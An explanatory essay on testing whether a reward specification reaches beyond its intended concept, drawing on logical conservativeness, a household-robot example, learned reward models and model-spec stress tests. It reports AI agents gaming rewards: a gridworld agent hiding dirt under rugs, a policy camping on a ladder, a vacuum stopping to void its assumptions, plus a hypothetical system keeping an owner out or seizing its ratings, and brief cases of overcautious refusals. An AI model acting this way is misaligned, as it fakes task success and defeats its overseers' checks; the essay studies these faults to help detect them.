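# Checking that a learned reward specification affects only the concept it defines

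## What it means for a specification to reach beyond its concept

In artificial intelligence, a specification is any statement of what counts as good or permitted behaviour for a system. It can be a definition in logic, a requirement on how events unfold over time, a formula that assigns points to outcomes, or a set of written principles. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish written principles for their language models, and *SpecEval* (2025) measured how well 16 models follow such documents. Most specifications are meant to capture a single property, called the intended concept, such as the tidiness of a room or the politeness of an answer. Some reach beyond that concept. For example, a specification of tidiness may rule out situations that have nothing to do with tidiness, and a score for politeness may rise with the length of the answer.

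Definitions in logic can have a version of this fault. A definition should give a word its meaning without letting anyone prove new facts about the world. Logicians call a definition that meets this condition conservative. They can state the condition exactly, and for some logics an algorithm can decide whether a definition meets it. Rewards learned from human judgements are harder to check because they contain no statements to prove.

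### The tidy room

For example, a household robot might earn reward for a tidy living room. Suppose the specification's ground vocabulary, the terms that are already defined and must not change, describes whether the floor is empty, whether a person is present and whether the vase is intact. Each of these can be true or false, so there are eight possible situations. "Tidy" is the new term, and its definition has to settle which of the eight it covers.

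*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses a fictional office-cleaning robot to illustrate several kinds of accident. In one, the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.

Robots of this sort usually learn by reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts in an environment and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the standard formulation. There is a set of states (for the robot, the situation in the room and its own position), a set of actions, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. A reward function r assigns a number to each state and action, for instance 1 for every step on which the room is tidy. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions: it gives the probability of each action in each state. Training looks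 for a policy with a high expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward ten steps away counts for about 60% of the same reward now, which gives the robot a reason to hurry past vases. For a language model the prompt plays the part of the state, the response is the action, and the policy is the model's probability distribution over responses.

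In chess a programmer can simply write the reward down. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, assigns 1 to a won position, −1 to a lost one and 0 to everything else. Nobody has such a list for tidiness or politeness, so developers often fit a reward model, a function that learns to score behaviour from human judgements. People see two responses, a and b, and pick one. The usual statistical model of their choices is

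probability that a person prefers a to b = σ(r(a) − r(b)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Equal scores predict an even split, and a two-point lead predicts that the higher-scoring response wins about 88% of the time. Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Developers then use the fitted function as the reward when they train or select a policy.

Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human comparisons. A user asked who the South African president was. The losing answer was "Jacob Zuma". The winning answer named Cyril Ramaphosa, but it was also many times longer and ended with advice to check a recent source. The label records which answer won but not why. A reward model that fits many pairs like this one may end up rewarding length and hedging as well as accuracy.

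Van Roy describes a fitted reward that went wrong in practice. People compared clips of the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player must climb a ladder to reach a key. The policy trained on the resulting reward climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. According to Van Roy, people's choices had reflected where the player was heading, and the fitting procedure turned that into reward for being on the way there.

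### What logic asks of a definition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) sets out two classical requirements for a definition that introduces a new word by stipulation. Conservativeness requires that the definition establish nothing new that can be stated in the old vocabulary. For example, stipulating what a word means can't make Mercury larger than Venus. Eliminability requires that every statement containing the new word have an equivalent without it.

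Let L be the ground language with any axioms it has, let L⁺ be L plus the new word and its definition, and let ⊢ mean "proves".

- Conservativeness: for every formula A of L, if L⁺ ⊢ A, then L ⊢ A.
- Eliminability: for every formula A of L⁺, there is a formula B of L such that L⁺ ⊢ A ↔ B.

Here are four attempts at "tidy". The arrow → means "if … then", ↔ means "exactly when", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

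| Attempt | Situations still possible, of 8 | Conservative? | Eliminable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy ↔ Empty | 8 | yes | yes |
| Tidy → Empty | 8 | yes | no |
| Tidy ↔ Empty, and also Tidy → ¬Person | 6 | no | yes |
| Tidy ↔ (Empty ∧ ¬Person) | 8 | yes | yes |

The attempt with two clauses is the faulty one. Together, its clauses imply Empty → ¬Person, which means that nobody is there whenever the floor is empty. This claim does not contain the word "tidy", and it could not be proved before the specification was added. A person standing on an empty floor is a witness to the fault, a concrete case that was possible until the specification ruled it out. There are two such cases, one with the vase intact and one with it broken. The definition is still eliminable, because "empty" can replace "tidy" everywhere.

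Tidy → Empty fails in the opposite way. It rules out no situation, but it leaves open whether an empty floor is tidy, so it provides no definition that could replace the word "tidy".

The last row matters most for anyone screening a specification, because it passes both demands and is still a bad account of tidiness. Under its definition, a room stops being tidy the moment somebody walks in. It passes because it only sorts the eight situations and removes none. A definition that equates a new predicate with a condition in ground terms will always pass, as long as the condition has no stray variables. (With a stray variable, the definition can contradict itself. If a number x is G exactly when x > y and x < 10, with y left open, then 5 is G when y = 1 and not G when y = 7.) Finding the fault in the last row requires comparing it with the intended concept.

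The definition of conservativeness above is the syntactic version, which concerns proofs. The semantic version concerns interpretations, the ways of assigning meanings to a language's terms that satisfy its axioms. For the robot, an interpretation of L is one of the eight situations. The semantic version requires that any formula of L true in every interpretation of L⁺ was already true in every interpretation of L. A stricter, strong semantic version requires that every interpretation M of L have an expansion M⁺, meaning an interpretation of L⁺ with the same objects and the same values for the old terms. In other words, it must be possible to give the new word a meaning that fits the definition in every situation that was possible before.

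In the tidy room, all three versions agree because each of the eight situations has a ground formula that describes it completely. If a definition excludes one, the negation of that formula becomes a new theorem. With infinitely many objects, the versions can differ. Suppose the ground vocabulary has names a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, all for different objects, and we add a new name c with the axioms c ≠ a₀, c ≠ a₁ and so on. Any proof uses only finitely many of these axioms, and we can satisfy those by letting c name an object later in the list, so nothing new about the old objects becomes provable. But in an interpretation where the list contains every object, c can't name any of them without violating an axiom, so the strong version fails. The strong version is probably the most useful for practical screening, because a tester can look for an old situation in which the new axioms can't be satisfied.

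A definition can violate conservativeness without looking suspicious. Hume's Principle, which some philosophers of mathematics treat as a definition of "the number of", states that the number of Fs equals the number of Gs exactly when the Fs and Gs pair off one to one. Adding it to second-order logic makes it possible to prove, for any n, that at least n objects exist. The logician George Boolos found another principle of the same kind that is consistent by itself but contradicts Hume's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that conservative definitions never contradict each other in this way. Similarly, two engineers could write household rules that are each satisfiable alone but not together, one implying that somebody is always in the room and the other that nobody ever is.

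Whether a definition is conservative also depends on the ground language, including its axioms. If the robot runs only while the family is out, its engineers might take ¬Person as an axiom. The two-clause definition of "tidy" is then conservative, because the ground language can already prove Empty → ¬Person. If the family comes home early, the axiom no longer holds, and without it the same definition is not conservative.

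These criteria are traditionally but mistakenly credited to the Polish logician Stanisław Leśniewski. In *Busting a Myth about Leśniewski and Definitions*, Urbaniak and Hämäri (2012) report that no known passage in his published or unpublished work discusses them. His systems also allow creative definitions, which make it possible to prove new things. Among Polish logicians of the 1920s and 1930s, Łukasiewicz and Ajdukiewicz are more likely sources.

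### Why the fault is worse in an agent

In a textbook, a non-conservative definition does limited harm. Empty → ¬Person is false when a guest stands on a clear floor, and a reader who notices this will reject the definition. If no guest ever stands there, the implication has no effect. But a robot instructed to satisfy the specification has a reason to change the room when the room doesn't match it. If a guest is standing on a clear floor, Empty → ¬Person becomes true again when the guest leaves or something lands on the floor. If the robot must also make the room tidy, both requirements can be met only if the guest leaves.

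Unlike a textbook definition, a robot's specification is supposed to change the world. Adding the requirement "the room is tidy" to the definition Tidy ↔ Empty implies that the floor is empty. This is a new consequence in the ground vocabulary, and it is the reason for buying the robot. So only the definition has to be conservative. The requirement should instead be checked for effects beyond those the intended concept accounts for, such as a guest ending up in the hallway, whereas an empty floor is an intended effect.

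There is direct evidence that trained agents make a condition true by whatever means earn reward. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a 5 × 5 grid with four dirty cells and a bin. The agent could carry dirt to the bin or throw a rug over it. Its reward came from a simulated sensor that counted cells that did not read as dirty, including those under a rug. Osei first ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that only covered dirt averaged 24.0 on the sensor, the maximum, and the one that took dirt to the bin averaged 23.9, so the reward gave almost no reason to prefer real cleaning. Osei then trained an agent on the sensor reward for 500 episodes, with some extra guidance towards the dirt. The final policy scored 23, laid two rugs and delivered nothing to the bin.

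Osei used one fixed layout and put the loophole there on purpose, so the result doesn't show how often real specifications contain one. The sensor's rule is also conservative, because "clean means empty or covered" excludes no arrangement of dirt and rugs, just as the last row of the table excludes no arrangement of people. The experiment does support the claim about agents, since an agent given ordinary training learned the easy way to make the condition true. Amodei and colleagues had already suggested that a cleaning robot might cover messes with something it cannot see through, or disable its own vision. Logical specifications are open to a similar trick. In *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018), a robot vacuum that must avoid the cat can meet its specification by stopping at the first move, which makes the assumption about the cat false.

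The vase case is different because Tidy ↔ Empty implies nothing about vases. The definition is fully conservative, yet the robot may still break a vase. Amodei and colleagues attribute this to indifference. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly treats the others as worthless, so the agent will sacrifice them for even a tiny gain. This problem can be seen only in the robot's behavior, because the definition has no false implication for an inspection to find.

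### The other meaning of "conservative"

Writers on AI safety mostly use "conservative" to mean cautious, and the two senses are easy to confuse because both appear in discussions of faulty rewards. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) call training conservative when it keeps a policy close to a reference policy. In their experiment, their measure of accumulated damage from reward hacking rose from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8 as training became more conservative, though three settings are too few to establish a trend. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) discuss the related idea of pessimism, which lowers a learned reward wherever the reward model is uncertain. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) uses "conservative" for an agent that keeps its ability to pursue other objectives.

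The entry *conservative concept*, on the forum LessWrong, applies the cautious sense to concepts, so a conservative boundary admits as few cases as possible. A definition can meet both this standard and the logical criterion and still cause trouble. If every example of a tidy room happened to be a photograph with nobody in it, the cautious boundary would be Empty ∧ ¬Person. This definition excludes no situation, so it also meets the logical criterion, but a robot rewarded for satisfying it would have a reason to clear the room of people.

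Papers on rewards also use "conservative" in a third sense, which comes from vector calculus and has no bearing on definitions. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) requires a learned vector field to be conservative, meaning that it is the gradient of a single function.

### Exact for logic, an analogue for scores

For a specification in logic, conservativeness is a yes-or-no property, and a single counterexample shows that a definition lacks it in the strong semantic sense. A reward model has no axioms or theorems. It assigns a number to every input, so it never makes a situation impossible. Liu and colleagues point out that adding the same constant to every reward leaves the fit to the comparisons unchanged, so the rewards have no fixed zero. No score therefore marks where a room starts to count as tidy, unless somebody adds a threshold afterwards.

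The idea of a witness still applies to a learned reward model. If the model gives different scores to two equally tidy rooms, one with a person in it and one without, the pair shows that the score responds to something other than tidiness. But a tester who finds no difference in a thousand pairs has learned only about those pairs, whereas a proof of conservativeness would cover every case.

Exact statements are possible again when a reward function is written out in full, though they concern a different property, unhackability. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two rewards unhackable if no change of policy raises one and lowers the other. Over the set of all stochastic policies, only trivial pairs qualify, in which either both rewards rank the policies in the same order or one reward is constant.

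As of December 2026, no standard test for reward models is called a conservativeness test, but researchers look for the same kind of fault under other names. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes a "spurious-feature audit", which scrambles a text to see whether a metric depends on what the text says, then checks whether the metric is still linked to human preferences when a suspect variable is held fixed. The paper counts a feature as spurious when its link to the preference label comes from something other than quality, so the audit requires quality to be defined first.

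## Stating the intended concept and what must stay unchanged

A tester can't tell whether a specification affects anything beyond its intended concept until somebody has written that concept down. Screening therefore starts with a short document, finished before anyone looks at the learned score. It states the intended concept, lists the ground vocabulary, names a baseline for comparison and sets a tolerance, which is the largest unexplained difference the tester will accept.

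The concept has to be defined independently of the reward model's score. If "polite" means "scores highly on the reward model", the scores can never be wrong about politeness, and the model's bonus for long answers counts as part of being polite.

For the household robot, the document might say that a room is tidy when nothing is lying on the floor, whether or not anyone is in the room. That last condition rules out Tidy ↔ (Empty ∧ ¬Person), which met both logical requirements. The engineers would then list the ground terms and add a note beside each. The floor may change, since clearing it is the job, but the robot shouldn't break the vase or drive anyone out.

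### Baseline and tolerance

For a definition in logic, the baseline is the ground language before the definition is added. For an agent, there is more than one possible baseline. Suppose a guest arrives at five and always leaves at six. The guest's absence at seven looks like the robot's effect if the baseline is the room at five, but not if the baseline is what would have happened had the robot stayed in its dock.

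*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues) describes a measure of impact that uses the docked robot as its baseline. The designer picks a "null" policy, such as doing nothing, and a variable V that summarizes the state of the world in a few key features. The impact of a policy is the distance between the distribution of V under that policy and its distribution under the null policy. For a single yes-or-no feature, this distance can be the difference in probability. If a guest is in the room 30% of the time with the robot docked and 10% of the time with it running, the impact on that feature is 20 percentage points.

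A tolerance sets how many of those points are too many. Judgements of text need one because they vary even when nothing relevant has changed, whereas in logic a single witness is enough to show that an extension is not conservative. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, had language models decide which of two answers a written principle favoured. When two different models both thought the principle applied, they picked the same answer 73.0% of the time. A model agreed with itself only 80.5% of the time, so a tester who allowed 10% disagreement would have failed a model compared with itself. These were short principles that a language model had extracted from preference data, and better-drafted ones may give steadier results. It makes sense to measure the judge's noise first and set the tolerance above it. The tolerance can also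 differ from term to term, since most households would accept a higher rate of moved cushions than of broken vases.

### A verdict holds only for the list behind it

If the ground vocabulary is too short, the tester misses harm. A robot that breaks a vase every week passes a screen that doesn't cover vases. An optimiser may also disturb what its objective leaves out. In a passage that Taylor and colleagues quote, the computer scientist Stuart Russell writes that it will often "set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Whether a logical definition is conservative also depends on the vocabulary. The two-clause definition of "tidy" that excluded people from clear floors becomes conservative if the vocabulary covers only the floor and the vase.

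A list that is too long causes the opposite problem. Taylor and colleagues imagine asking a system to build a house while keeping its impact low. If V includes where the owner lives and the owner's career, moving into the finished house counts as a large impact. Someone can dismiss this false alarm in a test, but it is worse in training because the system could lower its impact score by building the house and then keeping the owner out.

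They suggest sorting effects by cause. Effects that follow from the house being finished are probably intended, and other effects, such as stripping the neighbours' houses for materials, probably aren't. They admit that this rule is imperfect. If a bad design makes the house collapse, the collapse follows from the house having been built, but it isn't intended. Spending money on materials doesn't follow from the finished house, but the owner will accept it. Somebody therefore has to ask the owner. For a screen, this means recording beside each term whether it must stay fixed, may change because the concept requires it, or may change up to a limit.

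No procedure can show that a list of what must stay unchanged is complete, so a report that a specification "passed" is of little use without the list.

### What examples leave open

Examples are a poor substitute for a written concept because different rules can fit the same examples. *Conservative concept boundary*, an entry by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on the explanatory site Arbital, describes an unstated rule that 3, 5, 13 and 19 fit and 4, 14 and 28 don't. Four rules from the entry match all seven answers but give different answers for other numbers.

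| Rule | 7 | 9 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | yes | yes | yes |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | yes | yes | no |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | yes | no | no |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | no | no | no |

Two well-chosen questions are enough to separate the four rules, while ten more about even numbers wouldn't help. The first question is about 9, and the second is about 21 if the answer was yes or 7 if it was no. A tester can check a specification the same way, by writing down rival readings that fit every example so far and then looking for a case on which they disagree.

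Real data can also fit unintended concepts that nobody has written down. The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich told Taylor and colleagues about a classifier in his laboratory that learned to tell types of bugs apart on microscope slides with remarkable accuracy. The laboratory had made the slides for different types on different days, and the size of the bubbles in them varied with the day, so the classifier had learned to tell the types apart by the bubbles. Language models show a related effect. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical fine-tuning can end up with different values, depending on which written specification they were trained on first. The fine-tuning examples evidently fitted both sets of values.

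Some learning methods detect this sort of ambiguity themselves. In "knows what it knows" learning, the system keeps every hypothesis that still fits, answers only when they all agree, and otherwise refers the case to a person. It would refer 9. According to Taylor and colleagues, efficient versions existed only for simple families of hypotheses, and the guarantees hold only if one hypothesis in the family is correct. If the family contains "bubble size" and "slide colour" but nothing about bugs, the remaining hypotheses may all agree on a wrong answer, which the system would then give.

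### Narrow boundaries and Christiano's reply

Yudkowsky proposes preferring, among the rules that fit, one that is simple but also admits as few cases as possible. With the seven numbers, that favours the primes from 3 to 19 over all odd numbers. The bare list of four numbers is narrower still, but it isn't simple and excludes every new case.

Taylor and colleagues illustrate the same point with a system that is shown 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects and then has to make a screwdriver. The simplest concept that separates the two groups may include extremely tiny screwdrivers, which are cheap to produce. The narrowest possible concept includes only the original 10,000, so nothing new the system made would count as a screwdriver.

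A narrow boundary is attractive because it might exclude dangers nobody listed. In Arbital's example, a system must make a burrito that is safe to eat. Showing it a burrito poisoned with botulinum toxin, labelled as a bad example, may not teach it to avoid ricin, and adding a ricin example may not teach it to avoid radioactive iodine. But the good examples contain no poison, so a narrow boundary around them might exclude all three. The boundary has to enclose the burritos themselves, not pictures of them, because a safe burrito and a poisoned one can look identical.

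A narrow boundary also keeps whatever the good examples happen to share, such as the absence of people from every photograph of a tidy room. Yudkowsky doubts that a narrow boundary would remain safe under strong optimisation, because a search for the most extreme case inside it may still find a dangerous one. Taylor and colleagues weren't sure that a single natural notion of a suitably narrow concept exists.

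The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016) made a more basic objection in a comment on the burrito problem. He distinguished two situations. In the first, we hope the system will extend "burrito" to new cases as we intended, and Christiano felt hopeless about that. In the second, "burrito" means whatever a particular judging process would accept given enough time, and we can actually run the process. In that case, he argued, a system that can learn the concept "definitely a burrito" will use it without an added preference for narrow boundaries, because it earns reward by making definite burritos.

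Yudkowsky replied that generalising narrowly from sample burritos looked much easier than defining an ideal test for them, which might have to cover every poison that people could detect with enough computing power. He also asked whether the system could seize control of the ratings, or use a poison unknown to the people who built the judge. Christiano thought the disagreement was about how strong the judge has to be. If it need only be modestly stronger than the system making burritos, the problem is manageable. A judge that checks 1% of burritos can use 50 times as much computing power on each one as the producer did, and the total rises by only half. Christiano thought this was probably the real situation but wasn't certain. He said the biggest open problem for his approach was finding a strategy that lets the judge win.

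Christiano's argument is stronger when the goal is to screen a specification. A preference for narrow boundaries decides which way to err, but it adds no information about what anybody meant. A screen needs that information, preferably as a procedure that people can run on a test case, and they can spend an hour on each case. Yudkowsky's worry about unknown poisons still applies, though. A judge who never thinks of testing for ricin will miss it, just as a ground vocabulary that leaves out the vase can't represent what happens to it.

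### Concepts written as prose

For language models, the intended concept is often stated in a long document. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* splits Anthropic's published constitution into 205 separately testable statements and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197. This clarifies what each statement requires, but many faults appear only when two statements apply at once, and a list of principles usually doesn't specify how to combine them. Clifford and colleagues kept the principles fixed and compared a language model's overall judgement with a majority vote across the principles. The two methods agreed on 73.4% of cases. The specification should therefore include the rule for combining principles.

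Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for such conflicts in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty". Three language models then wrote user requests that forced a trade-off between the two values in a pair, along with variants in which the user leaned towards one side. In one, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs, with no caveats. Removing refusals and incomplete attempts left more than 410,000 scenarios.

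Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers for each of the two values, from 0 (extremely opposed to it) to 6 (extremely in favour), and then placed the twelve answers on both scales. The disagreement score is the larger of the two standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at 1.5, which a score can reach only if the highest and lowest placements on a scale are at least 3 points apart, the distance from neutral to either extreme. Of about 300,000 varied scenarios, more than 70,000 showed substantial divergence across most of the models.

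Zhang and colleagues tested whether disagreement points to faults in a specification, using OpenAI's Model Spec, the only detailed specification that was public at the time. Three judge models read the whole document and decided by majority whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with it. Zhang and colleagues were most interested in scenarios where all five answers failed, because varied answers should include at least one acceptable answer if the specification allows any.

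| 1,000 scenarios drawn from | All five answers pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among the twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

All five failed in 0.7% of the scenarios with the least disagreement and 9.7% of those with the most. They read some of these failures and found real contradictions. The Model Spec includes instructions to assume the best intentions and to avoid providing risky information, so a request with a possible research use can have no compliant answer.

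Disagreement is therefore a good way to decide where to look, but a poor basis for a verdict by itself, since even where disagreement was high, about nine scenarios in ten had at least one answer that passed. The figures also depend heavily on the judges, whose agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If one judge's objection is enough to fail an answer, the share of scenarios with no passing answer rises from 9.7% to 49.4%.

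The judges' disagreements are informative, however. A parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. OpenAI's o3 judged that the answer complied because it contained nothing scientifically false. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out two established theories violated the factual accuracy requirement. Both judges had the same text and the same answer, but the text didn't specify whether an omission can count as inaccurate.

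In logical terms, this resembles a failure of eliminability more than a failure of conservativeness. "Factual" in the Model Spec is like "tidy" in Tidy → Empty, where two judges can disagree about whether a clear floor is tidy without either breaking the rule. A specification could therefore produce perfect agreement and still affect more than the concept it defines, as Tidy ↔ (Empty ∧ ¬Person) would.

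Experimental evidence supports blaming the text. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) gave five models 56 rules adapted from Claude's constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the scenarios. They then kept the wording of the five most disputed rules but told every model how to read it, for instance narrowly or according to its purpose. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the models got no such instruction, so some of it must have come from the models reading the rules differently.

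More detailed definitions can also reduce disagreement between models. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, replaced paragraph-long definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime with documents that explain how to classify borderline cases. The harassment document is more than 300 lines long. Disagreement fell by a factor of up to 57, to under 3 conversations per 1,000 for the strongest models. Ambiguous text causes similar problems outside language models. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) compared two independently built implementations of the same six written protocols and found 60 groups of cases in which they behaved differently. In 32 of these groups, the implementations took conflicting actions, such as one accepting a message that the other rejected.

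### Other reasons why models disagree

Before rewriting a specification, a tester should rule out causes of disagreement between models that are unrelated to its wording. The simplest is that models from different companies have trained on different documents, so the comparison among OpenAI's five models is more informative than the one among all twelve. Another is that some models run with added components. Zhang and colleagues traced many disagreements on biology between Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet to a safety classifier attached only to Opus, which blocked a harmless request for a study plan in synthetic biology.

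Weaker models may also fail to follow clear instructions. Berlin and Swanda found that, when given the detailed definitions, GPT-5.4 Mini stayed close to the full GPT-5.4, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano disagreed about ten times as often.

The answers a test allows can also affect its results. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 24 models endorsed in the abstract with the choices they made in concrete dilemmas. When the abstract questions allowed "equal preference" or "depends" as answers, the correlation between values and choices rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for one large Llama model. When the dilemmas allowed those answers too, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below, because so few firm choices remained. Forced choices can make a model with no settled view appear to disagree with another model.

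A reviewer can usually separate these causes only by reading the disputed cases. OpenAI does something similar for the evaluation suite described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). Reviewers check whether the scoring rubric, the grading model's reading or the human label was at fault.

Agreement between models needs the same scrutiny as disagreement. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, and the judges found that the refusals broke the Model Spec's rule about presenting any point on the spectrum of opinion. Zhang and colleagues trace this to a conflict between that rule and the spec's demand for factual accuracy, which a test based only on disagreement would have missed. Berlin and Swanda warn that models from one family share biases, so they may all fill a gap in a specification the same way. *Validating Autoformalized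 Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) gives an example from programming. Models translated a task description into two formal languages, and most translations within each language agreed. But the two majorities disagreed on how to treat an empty word, which the description had left open.

### When the system's categories change

So far we have assumed that the ground vocabulary is fixed. But a system that learns may replace the categories used in its specification, and then the list no longer describes anything the system represents. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is the model of the world that an agent uses to predict and evaluate its actions. In his example, an agent's goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum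 model that contains no atoms as basic objects, its goal is no longer well defined.

His remedy uses a map φ that translates each new state into an old one, or into a probability distribution over old ones. If the old goal U assigns a value to each old state, the new goal is U∘φ, which gives each new state the value of its translation. De Blanc chooses φ together with a map in the other direction, adjusting both until each model, when translated, predicts the effects of actions and the sensor readings about as well as the other.

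De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then discovers that there are five cells. The best map from ten runs matched the new right-hand cell to the old one with near certainty, so the agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end. The middle cell had no clear counterpart, so the map split it almost evenly between the two old inner cells. If the goal had been to stand in one of those inner cells, the middle cell would have been worth about half a point, a value nobody had specified. The method also assumes that the sensors and actions stay the same, and he says it isn't practical for large models.

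Stuart Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for a wider range of cases, from a car in a new colour to a revolution in physics. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, he describes a system that earns reward for images labelled "happy". At first, every such image shows a smiling person with the word "happy" written across it. Once the system can change the text, the smile and the word no longer always appear together, and the original reward doesn't determine which of them counts. Armstrong proposes that the system notice this and generate several candidates for what the reward might mean. Sometimes a concept has only one successor, but temperature had at least two, the quantity used in physics and the feeling of being hot or cold.

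The candidate concepts worth considering depend on which features vary separately in the data. Armstrong's example is a set of images with one handwritten digit above another, where both are 0 or both are 1. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower, but each curve of each digit would distinguish the images equally well. The useful distinction is between upper and lower if the system later sees a 0 above a 1, and between left and right if it sees digits whose left and right halves don't match. Armstrong says no theory guarantees that extending a concept this way will work, or shows that it must fail.

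There are partial results on when translation is possible. *Natural Latents* (2025) considers two agents that make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden variables, and gives conditions under which one agent can be sure that its variables are a function of the other's. The conditions still work when they hold only approximately. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a linear translation between ontologies as a linear map that recovers the old features from the new ones. That definition suggests a quick check after any upgrade. If two situations have different old features but identical new ones, no translation exists, linear or otherwise. For example, if the robot's new vision system labels both intact and broken vases "ornament", its engineers have to restore the distinction, or find another sensor for it, before they can test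 whether the robot leaves the vase alone.

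## Testing a definition written in logic

Once the intended concept and the ground vocabulary are written down, a tester can check a logical definition without collecting any data. The tester looks for a situation that the ground axioms allow but in which no meaning of the new word makes the definition true. With a handful of yes-or-no terms, a person can do this by hand. In richer languages the complete test becomes slow, and for some no program can decide every case, but faster checks are still useful.

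### Going through the assignments

Suppose the household robot learns about tidiness from labelled photographs and ends up with two rules:

- Empty → Tidy: an empty floor means tidy.
- Tidy → ¬Person: tidy means nobody present.

Both rules can fit the photographs as long as no photograph shows a person on an empty floor. The test checks, for each assignment of true and false to the ground terms, whether some value of "tidy" satisfies both rules. If the ground language has axioms, the test skips assignments that violate them. Neither rule mentions the vase, so each row below covers two of the eight assignments.

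| Floor empty? | Person present? | If Tidy is true | If Tidy is false | Still possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | both rules hold | Empty → Tidy fails | yes |
| yes | yes | Tidy → ¬Person fails | Empty → Tidy fails | no |
| no | no | both rules hold | both rules hold | yes |
| no | yes | Tidy → ¬Person fails | both rules hold | yes |

Together the rules exclude two of the eight assignments. Like the two-clause definition of "tidy", they imply Empty → ¬Person, and the witness is again a person on an empty floor.

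Each rule passes on its own. Empty → Tidy excludes nothing because every room could count as tidy, and Tidy → ¬Person excludes nothing because every room could count as untidy. The fault appears only when the rules are combined, so a tester has to recheck the whole set whenever the robot learns another rule.

Thirty ground terms have about a billion assignments, but there is a shortcut. Let φ be all the rules joined by "and". Replace "tidy" with true throughout φ, then separately with false, and join the two results with "or" (written ∨):

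- φ with Tidy true simplifies to ¬Person.
- φ with Tidy false simplifies to ¬Empty.
- Joined, they give ¬Person ∨ ¬Empty, which is equivalent to Empty → ¬Person.

The joined formula captures everything the rules imply about the ground vocabulary, so the rules are conservative exactly when this formula already follows from the ground axioms. A SAT solver, a program that searches for an assignment that makes a formula true, can test this. If it finds an assignment that makes the ground axioms true and the joined formula false, that assignment is a witness that the rules are not conservative. With k new terms there are 2ᵏ replacements to join, so a specification that introduces many terms is harder to test.

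### Carnap's reduction pairs

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap studied pairs of rules like these in *Testability and Meaning* (1936) while trying to define words such as "soluble". Under the definition "if it is put in water, it dissolves", a wooden match that burned up without ever touching water counts as soluble, because an "if" statement with a false condition is true.

Carnap's alternative was a partial definition called a reduction pair. It gives one test for applying the new term T and another for withholding it:

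S₁ → (R₁ → T)

S₂ → (R₂ → ¬T)

Here S₁ and S₂ are test conditions, and R₁ and R₂ are results. If all four held of the same object, it would be both T and not T, so the pair implies ¬(S₁ ∧ R₁ ∧ S₂ ∧ R₂), a claim about the world that doesn't contain T. Carnap recognised that a pair can have factual content even though it looks like a mere convention about a word.

The robot's two rules are a reduction pair whose test conditions always hold. Tidy → ¬Person is equivalent to Person → ¬Tidy, so R₁ is "the floor is empty" and R₂ is "a person is present". The pair's factual content is that the floor is never empty when a person is present.

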